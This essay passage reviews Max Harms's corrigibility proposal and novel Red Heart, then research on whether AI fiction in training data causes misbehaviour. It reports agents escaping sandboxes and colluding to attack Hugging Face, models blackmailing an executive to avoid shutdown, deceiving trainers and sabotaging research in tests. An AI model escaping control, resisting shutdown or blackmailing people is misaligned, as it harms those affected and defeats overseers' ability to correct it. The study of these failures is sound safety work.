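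In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped their sandboxes through a service they could use to install software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The case confirms that an opening left for useful work can defeat isolation, and that agents may break out just to complete a task, as Sandberg's Oracle did. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would defeat every box, because these agents were not superintelligent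 and OpenAI had left off safeguards that it normally uses. The agents also didn't have to persuade a human keeper, and some of them refused to take part.

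## Red Heart, a novel about an AI trained to accept correction

If a superintelligence can influence its keepers through anything they let it say, a lot depends on what it wants. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, proposes that its only goal should be for the people in charge of it to be able to correct it. His novel *Red Heart* (2025) is about a secret Chinese project that builds such an AI, called Yunna.

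Harms has been a researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, since 2017, according to its staff profile *Max Harms*. He self-published the novel. He told readers that few literary agents had been interested, and that one thought he would need a Chinese co-author and might get the book into stores by 2027. He decided that was too slow for a story about where AI might be in a few years.

Corrections Bookstore's sales page for *Red Heart* describes a novel in which the Chinese government has spent years and a great deal of money building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person in every area. Chen Bai returns to China after years abroad to work at a hidden laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. The staff think he is an expert in making AI do what its makers intend, but he is also stealing their research for the CIA. He expects to find a terrible weapon, but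 instead finds Yunna, who seems to offer humanity a harmonious future.

Harms first tried writing about a Chinese spy in an American project, but he told 80,000 Hours that this was too much like his day job. He also called the premise of *Red Heart* unrealistic, because he doesn't think China's leaders care enough about AGI or its safety to build Yunna. He thinks an author may choose an unlikely starting point but should then work out honestly what would follow. The novel can't show that anyone could train an AI like Yunna, because Harms starts by supposing that someone has. He argues in his non-fiction that it is possible.

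### Only one aim

Harms calls the person or group in charge of an AI its principal. A corrigible AI keeps its principal informed and able to step in, even after it becomes much more powerful than the principal. Harms gives the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia* as an example of the opposite. Mickey Mouse sets them to fill a cauldron with water, and they keep going when he begs them to stop.

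Researchers at MIRI at first wanted an AI that had a useful goal and would also let people switch it off. If the AI expects to do better by its own standards running than switched off, it has a reason to stop them. The researchers could add a reward for being off, but if that makes being off the better option, the AI will shut itself down at once or behave alarmingly so that somebody else does it. It is indifferent only when it values the two outcomes exactly equally. MIRI achieved this in a simple made-up problem, but the solution was contrived and fragile.

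Harms blames the AI's useful goal, because an AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to stay on, however much it also values being corrigible. Hogan's scientists had the same fear about TITAN. Harms advises against making corrigibility one aim among many in *0. CAST*, his 2024 overview of Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people "to guide, correct, and control them".

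Harms argues against trying to give the AI values so good that it wouldn't need correcting. Philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what is good, so nobody knows exactly what to ask for. Nobody can reliably train an AI to have precisely the values they choose, either. An AI with slightly wrong values will protect them, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve the ones it has now. Jack Williamson's humanoids, for example, mean well, but people can't correct their idea of harm.

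A small error in training might matter less when the goal is corrigibility. An AI that is mostly corrigible mostly wants people to find its faults, so it may help them make it more corrigible. Harms and others compare this to a ball that lands on the slope of a valley and rolls towards the bottom. Harms says that with most other goals the ground is flat, so the ball stays where it lands.

He also describes how this could go wrong with an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% devoted to making paperclips. If it weighs its aims in those proportions, it will escape when the gain in paperclips, measured on the same scale, is more than 99 times the loss in corrigibility. A weak AI couldn't make many paperclips after escaping, but a superintelligence could make an enormous number, so the weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. When his interviewer asked how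 anyone would know which aim would win, Harms said they wouldn't.

He doesn't recommend trying this. He would prefer nobody built a superintelligence, and says anyone who pursues his plan is threatening everyone on Earth. But some companies won't stop, and he thinks corrigibility is the least stupid thing for them to aim at.

### Why Yunna won't keep a secret

Harms thinks the difference between corrigibility and obedience is important, though the two sound alike. Suppose the principal orders an AI to shut down, not knowing that a spy in the server room will tamper with it once it is off. An obedient AI would just shut down, but a corrigible one would warn the principal about the spy before shutting down.

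In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Taylor Gordon Lunt describes a similar moment from the novel. Bai says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her principal. She says she will tell him, and will also report Bai's attempt to keep it secret. Lunt points out that this breaks the usual rules of a private conversation.

Yunna reports the embarrassing remark because her principal can't correct a problem he hasn't heard of. If she obeyed whoever was talking to her, she would agree to Bai's request. If she obeyed only her principal, she might still say nothing, because he hasn't ordered her to pass on such remarks and doesn't know there is one to ask about.

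Even if the remark is trivial, the request matters, because Bai is one of the people responsible for Yunna's character and he is asking her to have a private understanding with him. If she kept small secrets, her principal would have to trust her to decide which secrets were small, and her makers wanted to avoid relying on that kind of judgement. Bai is also a spy, so her principal would very much want to know what he says in private.

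It's less obvious why she tells Bai what she is going to do. Telling him is honest, but if he had been planning sabotage, the warning would have given him time to hide the evidence. An AI that cared only about keeping its principal in control might sometimes do better to report people without warning them.

| Situation | Obedient AI | Corrigible AI | AI with good values of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
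| The principal orders a shutdown, not knowing about a spy | Shuts down | Warns the principal, then shuts down | May stay on to stop the spy |
| Bai asks it to keep a secret | May keep it until the principal asks | Reports the secret and the request | Keeps it if it seems harmless |
| The principal wants to change its goals | Allows it | Helps, and points out other faults | May resist if it prefers its present goals |
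| The principal orders something cruel | Does it | Explains what will happen, then does it if he insists | Refuses |

Harms thinks obedience follows from corrigibility. If a hungry principal tells a corrigible AI that its only flaw is not having ordered him lunch, the AI can correct the flaw by ordering lunch. A good personal assistant is close to what Harms wants, since they follow instructions but also bring their boss decisions and facts the boss should know about.

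He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, that much of the book came from noticing a connection between corrigibility and Confucianism. A good minister in that tradition tells his ruler when the ruler is wrong but stays loyal to him. Some readers have noticed that Bai poses the same problem for the project as an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals, because he does good work and says the right things while waiting for his chance. Yunna's trainers, who have already misjudged Bai's loyalty, have to decide whether she is loyal.

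### What training might produce instead

Harms suggests that one way to train an AI for corrigibility is to show it many examples of a corrigible agent working with its principal, ask it what the agent will do next, and reward it for correct predictions. The trainers should also put it in situations where it has to act, such as one in which somebody is about to modify it. Asking it whether it is corrigible would be useless, because it would learn to say yes.

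Even then, the AI might learn something that only coincides with corrigibility in the examples. An AI that wanted to please its principal might report Bai's secret just as Yunna does, but later hide news that would upset him. Other training could also make it less corrigible. Harms thinks that practice on many math problems teaches an AI to keep going and gather resources, which gives it reasons to resist being stopped.

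In Shapira's debate, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, agreed that corrigibility would be excellent to have but doubted that Harms's method would produce it. Harms wanted developers to look for ways an AI wasn't corrigible and fix them one at a time. Gillen thought this was bad engineering when nobody understands how the AI works. He also pointed out that corrigibility may be a simple idea to people but hard to produce through training, which could instead produce something else that fits the same examples.

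Harms has come to accept part of this criticism. He compares the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic may stop the noise without fixing the fault, and usually finds this out by driving the car. But with a superintelligence, the first drive could kill everyone. Developers who don't know what else to check might remove every sign of trouble without fixing its cause. He also thinks the picture of the valley is too reassuring. A small adjustment to an AI's software can greatly change its behavior, so an attempt to nudge the ball downhill might knock it out of the valley.

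He also found a bad mistake in his own mathematics. He had proposed that a corrigible AI should maximize a person's power, which he measured by how much better things go for them when they act on their own values. In simplified form, the measure is

*power* = the average of *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*)).

Here *v* and *v′* are two sets of values picked at random. The AI produces an outcome *f*, which can depend on the person's real values, listed first, and the values their actions express, listed second. *v* scores both outcomes. The first term is large when the AI follows the values the person's actions express, which is what Harms wanted. But the AI can also increase the total by minimizing the second term, which describes people whose actions match their real values. When *v* and *v′* are the same, the two terms cancel, so the damage never lowers the total.

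An AI that maximized this measure would obey people who acted against their own values and ruin the world for people who acted on those values. Harms withdrew the formula and told readers not to trust his math. None of the researchers who had read his work seem to have spotted the problem. He still prefers corrigibility as a target, but it's worrying that someone who had thought about it so carefully could write nearly the opposite of what he meant.

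Lunt doubts that anyone could train Yunna with anything like current methods, because instilling corrigibility seems as hard as instilling any other specific value. Harms would answer that corrigibility is at least much simpler than goodness. That is probably right, but corrigibility may still be too hard to instill.

Experiments might help, but Harms told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that there had been basically none on corrigibility as he understands it. He suggested writing a set of test situations and scoring existing AI models on them. He also wanted to give members of the public a short definition of corrigibility and ask what a corrigible agent would do in various situations. If their answers varied widely, he would take this as evidence that corrigibility isn't one coherent idea.

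### Crystal Society

Harms's first novel, *Crystal Society* (2016), is about a very different AI from Yunna. Researchers load an AI onto a crystal supercomputer that controls an android. Without their knowledge, it splits into several minds with different goals, which share the body and compete with one another. The narrator, Face, wants as much esteem and respect from people as she can get.

Face has a reason to be charming and helpful, because people respect those who treat them well. But she would be just as happy with respect won by deceiving them. She and the android's other minds are under human control in a laboratory and want to get out. The researchers see one android, so they may mistake a deal between these competing minds for a settled character.

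*Crystal Society* illustrates why Harms doesn't want corrigibility to be one goal among several. If one of the android's minds wanted people to be able to correct the android, the others would have reasons to outmaneuver that mind, since a correction might remove them. Harms wrote Yunna without such competing goals.

He has also moved the point of view outside the AI. Face tells readers what she is up to, but readers know Yunna largely through Bai, who has to work out whether her openness is real. This makes *Red Heart* less useful for understanding how a corrigible mind works but more useful for understanding what it would be like to be responsible for one.

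Harms started *Crystal Society* in 2014, when many people who thought about AI expected a single system to take over before it had any rivals. Yudkowsky put the series in a tiny group of AI stories that are "not bloody stupid". In *Red Heart is Now Available*, the launch announcement he wrote as Raelifin, Harms says that several people who work on AI safety credit *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger. He adds that fiction can convince people of false things just as easily, so authors have a responsibility to be realistic.

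### Too hopeful, or not dramatic enough

Several reviewers thought *Red Heart* was unusually realistic. *A Review of Red Heart* (2025), by an AI safety researcher who is a friend of Harms, contains no complaints about the novel's science fiction elements. The reviewer found Yunna believable, though largely because she is so much like a human, and would have liked to see how she developed from something like ChatGPT. Xerxes Dotiwalla, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, praised the treatment of corrigibility in a promotional blurb on NetGalley.

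Lunt makes the most serious complaint that the novel is too hopeful, which is that nobody knows how to make an AI like Yunna. Gillen was criticizing Harms's research, not his novel, but the objections also apply to Yunna, because her trainers succeed at something Gillen thinks their methods wouldn't achieve.

In a 2025 blog review, also titled *Red Heart*, Bayesian Investor welcomed the novel as a relief from the "excessive gloom" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. But the blogger noticed how much luck the characters need. The blogger also complained that the characters talk about Yunna's rapid progress but seldom show it, which makes it hard to tell how urgent the race with other countries is.

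Shapira also wanted faster progress and "more fireworks". Harms kept the changes gradual on purpose, and thinks an AI going from chatting to running the planet within a few years is dramatic enough. His friend, reviewing the book, calls it a story of desperation but says the ending is neither utopia nor extinction.

### Who gives the orders

Whether a corrigible AI does good or harm depends on who controls it. Harms says he is proposing to build something that doesn't try to work out what is right, and that if bad people control it, bad things will happen. Tegmark's Omegas took power from everyone else by using a machine that seemed loyal. If Harms's plan worked perfectly, it would give any small group with a superintelligence the same opportunity.

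The principal can be someone other than the AI's user. For example, a company could train an AI to be corrigible to the company and then let customers use it. If a customer asks for help with a biological weapon, the AI can refuse, because helping would endanger the people at the company. The AI would also have to recognize who those people are. Anyone can type that they are the head of the company, so the AI should treat such a message as evidence, not proof.

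But if the principal wants the weapon, corrigibility doesn't give the AI a reason to refuse. In Herbert's novel, Timberlake refused Moonbase's order to install a colonist's brain because he had a compulsion to protect the colonists. A corrigible Timberlake would have explained why this was a terrible idea, but if Moonbase insisted, he would have chosen a colonist whose brain to use.

Making a larger group the principal would guard against one bad leader but would create new problems. If two members give opposite orders, the AI needs a rule for choosing between them. Letting any member shut it down is cautious, but then one member can stop everyone else from using it. A majority vote prevents this but lets the majority use the AI against the minority. Whoever decides who belongs to the group has more power than any of its members. Bayesian Investor was frustrated that the novel deals with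 this so briefly. The novel implies, without much justification, that humanity might have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI.

Harms told 80,000 Hours that people have to solve this problem as well as the technical one. He intends the novel as a criticism of arms races, and thinks it is "really dumb" to build an AGI first because somebody worse might. But it's hard to see who could safely be Yunna's principal in a race, since each government would see the other's choice as a reason to hurry.

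### What Yunna might be owed

According to the publisher's description, both sides treat Yunna as a mere tool. That is a serious charge if she is as human as the reviewer found her. Finch restricted his Machine from the outside, and it found ways around him, but Yunna's makers have tried to make sure she won't want to get around them. She might feel everything a person feels and still help her principal remove whatever he disliked about her.

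Her makers could say that this is better for her than the alternatives. Jax gets bored and wants to go out, and Moriarty wants to leave the holodeck. Yunna, if her training has worked, has no plans of her own for her principal to frustrate. Correction therefore wouldn't disappoint her, but it might still hurt her. A mind that cared only about being corrigible wouldn't object to pain unless it thought the pain was a fault its principal would want to know about. Her principal should therefore ask her about it, and he might get an honest answer, since she wants him to be well informed.

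Giving her values of her own would show her more respect and let her refuse to take part in an atrocity. But if those values were mistaken, she might defend them against everyone, and her makers have obligations to the people she could hurt as well as to her. This seems to me a strong reason to begin with corrigibility for a mind that could overpower humanity.

It is a much weaker reason to keep her corrigible. Harms himself thinks of corrigibility as a stepping stone to an AI with good values, and people can still give Yunna those values as long as she is corrigible. Under Harms's scheme, her principal would have to decide when she was ready, and he would lose his control over her by doing so.

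## What fiction about AI does to models trained on it

Harms wants novelists to be realistic because fiction can convince people of things that aren't true. Language models also train on novels, and some researchers think this changes how the models behave. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude had probably learned blackmail from text about evil AI, and that better stories had helped to stop it.

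### How a story could affect a model

Companies make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, including novels, news, research papers and arguments on Reddit. It can then continue a recipe, a divorce petition or a story about a murderous computer, because it has learned what tends to come next in each. In post-training, the company shapes the model into an assistant with a particular character. Post-training can't cover every situation, and in those it misses, the model may go back to predicting what an AI in a story would do.

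Fiction can influence a model without the model copying a scene. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. It had combined two facts about a chatbot and applied them to itself. In the same way, a model could combine "AIs resist being switched off" with "I am an AI".

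Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers intended. Alexander Turner, who studies it at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect, or the predictions may have caused the behaviour.

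One of the clearest cases involves research rather than fiction. Anthropic had published transcripts of an experiment in which an AI deceived its trainers. During training, Claude 4 sometimes played the part of that AI, probably because it had trained on the transcripts, and Anthropic had to do extra work to remove the deception.

### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in invented crises. In the best known, an AI handles email for a company called Summit Bridge. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

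These figures don't measure how often the models blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately gave the models no other way to achieve their goals and knew of no model that had blackmailed anyone outside a test.

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why Claude resorted to blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in the training on good conduct or in the training on other tasks. Or it might have failed to cover situations like the test, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think this gap is mainly responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's training on good conduct used ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail test the model has an email account and acts by itself. The model's behaviour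 also improved during further training, which would be strange if that training were the cause.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved quite often when the scenario called the AI Claude, and much more often when it used a randomly chosen name instead. They believe that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and plays the AI in it, while the name Claude brings back some of the character that post-training gave it.

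This is good evidence that the model's better behaviour was partly tied to a name, which is a flaw in its training, but it's much weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from.

### Giving Claude better stories

To test whether stories could change the fallback behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They prompted the model to write new stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by the constitution. The stories came to 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a hundred long novels. They weren't specifically about blackmail or the other tests.

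The researchers trained one model on these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and another on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often.

The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good mental health. The AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what is happening in its mind. Many of the stories depict only a hard conversation with a user. When they added these stories to documents about the constitution, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test and the mixture.

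After training on a large, carefully made set of constitution documents and stories, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Since the documents were part of that training, we can't attribute the whole drop to the stories. The remaining rate is also still too high to trust the model with an email account. The researchers expect more text to lower the rate further, but they aren't sure why the stories work. The emphasis on mental health may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

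Their other experiments suggest a reason. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values. So the model learned more from the reasons than from the refusals, and a story can explain a character's reasons at length.

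Another set of transcripts, in which a person asks the AI for advice about an ethical problem and gets a thoughtful answer, was a more efficient remedy than fiction. Three million tokens of these transcripts worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, even though the AI in them isn't in danger and has no opportunity to blackmail anyone.

The improvements also lasted. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model to be harmless using reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good responses. The versions that had already trained on constitution documents kept their advantage, and the two kinds of training worked better together than either did alone. This comparison tested the documents, so it is weaker evidence that an effect from stories alone would last.

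According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test and others like it. The score is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic had also done this with the earlier Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A model can pass a test without having the character the test was supposed to detect, which was also Finch's difficulty with his 43rd Machine in *Person of Interest*.

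Anthropic was also studying its own models, using tests it designed and training text that Claude largely wrote. The researchers acknowledge that other companies might get different results, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. A company has an interest in concluding that its product's bad behaviour came from elsewhere and that the company has fixed it. The conclusion may still be true, but that interest is a good reason to want independent experiments.

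### Models that trained on different text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different text about AI, which Anthropic had not done. Most of the researchers work at Geodesic Research or British universities. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, making it far smaller than a leading commercial model.

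The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two versions got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

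The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, from *AI 2027*, a story about runaway AI, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Many of the scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers had used these scenarios to write the invented documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

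| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| The usual amount, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and a similar drop on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorized the answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The score of the model trained on little text about AI is harder to explain by guessing, and suggests that the usual discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse.

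All four models then got the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a kind of behaviour more easily when the model has already learned it well.

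They also found that adding good examples during roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer doesn't have to restart pretraining to use them. However, the average score on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a friendly AI, such as a cheerful, dependable companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker. Both sets did much worse than the documents about AIs facing dangerous choices, and the researchers call the result negative. Much of a novel is about scenery and other people, and these AIs were often minor characters in situations where little was at stake. The more successful documents also resembled the test questions much more closely.

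This may not contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic used larger models, made the AI central to its stories and had the narrator explain what the AI was thinking. It also mixed the stories with documents about the constitution. If both results hold, stories help only under some conditions, and the kind of story may matter a good deal. A story about Huckleberry's AI companion may teach a model that AIs are good company without teaching it how to act when it has access to an executive's emails.

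Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than managing a company's email, and Tice and colleagues' models weren't capable enough for a test like Anthropic's. The two studies complement each other because Anthropic tested capable models without controlling everything they had read in pretraining, while Tice and colleagues controlled the pretraining data but tested weak models.

### Asking models what HAL should have done

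*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested models on questions taken from science fiction, to which they ought to give alarming answers if they simply copied fictional AIs. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, had a language model recall the moments in 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model then wrote 9,056 questions, with 53,384 possible answers.

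In one question, a robot that has compacted rubbish alone for centuries finds a green sprout in a boot. In another, a ship's computer has just killed one crew member, and a second crew member is asking it to open the doors. People judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions, and the researchers counted only the answers on which the judges agreed.

By this measure, the fictional machines had done what people wanted 21.2% of the time, while a current model agreed with people 79.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.8% when the researchers gave the model a set of rules of conduct they had drawn up from the stories. A prompt designed to make the model misbehave cut agreement to 23.3%, close to the fictional machines' rate, but the rules raised it to 92.3%.

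The 21.2% figure supports one part of the case against science fiction, that its machines usually behave badly, at least at important moments. The other figures are evidence against the idea that a model will do whatever it has read about, because the model had learned these plots well enough to write the questions and still mostly rejected what the machines did.

However, *SciFi-Benchmark* mostly tests whether a model can judge what is right, and a model can do that without acting on its judgement. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model deciding to blackmail Kyle writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then goes ahead because the stakes are high.

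The questions are also only as accurate as the model's memory. In the one about *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet plans a nuclear attack to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. The researchers reasonably say that a good dilemma doesn't have to match the script, but the mistake changes Skynet's motive from self-protection to a misguided concern for others.

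Some of the rules drawn from fiction repeat the problems in the stories. One, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". Hogan's Spartacus could have used that rule to justify violence against the people cutting its power, and Asimov had good reason to rank a robot's survival last. The researchers know about the problem, and their software rejected 579 other rules on ethical grounds while compiling one set of 128.

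### Whether science fiction is to blame

Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. On X, Anthropic said it believed the source was broader, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Such text includes novels, but also news reports, worried blog posts and research like Anthropic's own. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentions only the fiction. Thubron's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (2026) reports that Elon Musk asked whether it was Yudkowsky's fault and then added "Maybe me too".

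None of the experiments traces the blackmail to a particular novel, or even to fiction in general. Training on good stories reduced it, but so did training on conversations in which Claude gave advice. Either remedy could work without reversing the cause, so the stories' effect doesn't show that the model blackmailed Kyle because of fiction it had read.

Tice and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, because they removed text and the model improved. But their filter took out science fiction, research and journalism together. The filtered model also still chose badly nearly a third of the time, so text about AI can't be the only problem. Some of those choices may have been guesses. The model could have learned others from text about people, which includes blackmail both in novels and in real life.

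Somebody could test the claim by training three versions of a model: one without fiction about AI, one without non-fiction about AI, and one without either. If the first behaved much better than the second, that would suggest the fiction does more harm than the non-fiction. But each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, and a model capable of handling Kyle's email would take far more.

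A science fiction writer who reads Transformer rejects the idea that AI learns bad behaviour from human writing. The writer argues that fictional AIs behave badly because their goals make it reasonable, and that a real AI would have the same reasons whatever it had read. Hogan's scientists argued the same way about TITAN. The writer also thinks that any mind intelligent enough to know how to be good will know how to be bad.

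The blackmail transcripts fit this argument well. In the example that Kutasov and colleagues give, the model is instructed to serve American interests and reasons that it can't do so if Kyle shuts it down. The transcripts also fit Anthropic's explanation, because the argument appears in the text that models train on, and a model's words would be much the same whether it worked the argument out afresh or repeated it from that text. Both explanations can be true, since stories might make a model quicker to find an argument that it could have found anyway.

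The blogger nostalgebraist also found Anthropic's scenario too much like a story, according to a commenter on *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*. The scenario has an affair, a shutdown and an inbox containing evidence of both, as a thriller might. If the model was playing a part, Anthropic may be right about the mechanism, but the test is a poor guide to what the model would do in an ordinary office. A proposal discussed there was to vary how dramatic a scenario is and see whether misbehaviour increases with the drama, even when the model is trying to predict realistically. That experiment would be useful, but real offices also have affairs and shutdowns, and the harm to Kyle would be the same if the model had mistaken him for a character.

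Other critics objected to Anthropic blaming anyone else. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* asks why the company doesn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity has written. IFLScience points out that in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had trained its models on their work without permission or payment. Novelists might feel that a company shouldn't use their books without asking and then complain about what's in them.

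The complaint is a fair criticism of Anthropic's public statements but a less fair one of the research. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in Anthropic's training, and they set out to fix it. Even if their explanation is entirely right, Anthropic chose Claude's training data and released Claude before training it how to behave with access to an email account.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has an interest in the matter because people have told it to stop publishing such stories in case they come true. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. The later experiments partly support this. Post-training narrowed the differences between the small models, and the right lessons almost eliminated blackmail in Claude. But a minor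 influence can still matter where post-training has gaps, and nobody knows in advance where those are.

### Whether cautionary stories should change

In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), Ed Finn, who writes about imagination, compares AI developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something that went well. Like Chiang's trainers, he thinks early experience matters, and he wants models to see good values applied in particular situations. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, has argued for using fiction and philosophy to explore how AI might do good.

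Better stories would be welcome, but novelists can't easily write them on the scale that training requires. A 100,000-word novel is about one four-millionth the size of the text that Tice and colleagues used to pretrain one of their small models. Rewriting the last chapter of one novel so that its murderous computer reforms would probably have no measurable effect on such a model. Developers can have a model write a hundred novels' worth of stories, as Anthropic did, and decide exactly when another model trains on them.

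Developers can also deal with existing stories without asking anyone to stop writing. Transformer describes two ways. Developers could filter out text about AI villains, though they might have to catch about 90% of it for this to work. Or they could label stories as good or bad examples, so that a model learns to recognize the bad kind. But in experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

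Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it. A model trained on no examples of that temptation may not recognize it, so stories in which an AI has a real opportunity to betray people could be better training than stories in which everyone is pleasant. Harms's Yunna is a more useful example than Huckleberry's companion because she tells Bai that she will report his secret.

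Filtering makes more sense for some research. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Transformer that developers should keep descriptions of security measures out of training data, so that a disloyal AI would have to work out for itself how to evade them and might make a mistake that people would catch. His argument applies much more to detailed accounts of how researchers monitor models than to most novels.

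These stories are more relevant to human readers than to models. In World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?*, Tom Gammarino suspects that technologists enjoyed the wonder in science fiction and ignored the warnings. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, a subject usually missing from films about robot uprisings. Making the AI kinder would not settle that question. Tegmark's Omegas take over the world with an AI that may be perfectly loyal to them, and training it on better stories would not restrain the Omegas.
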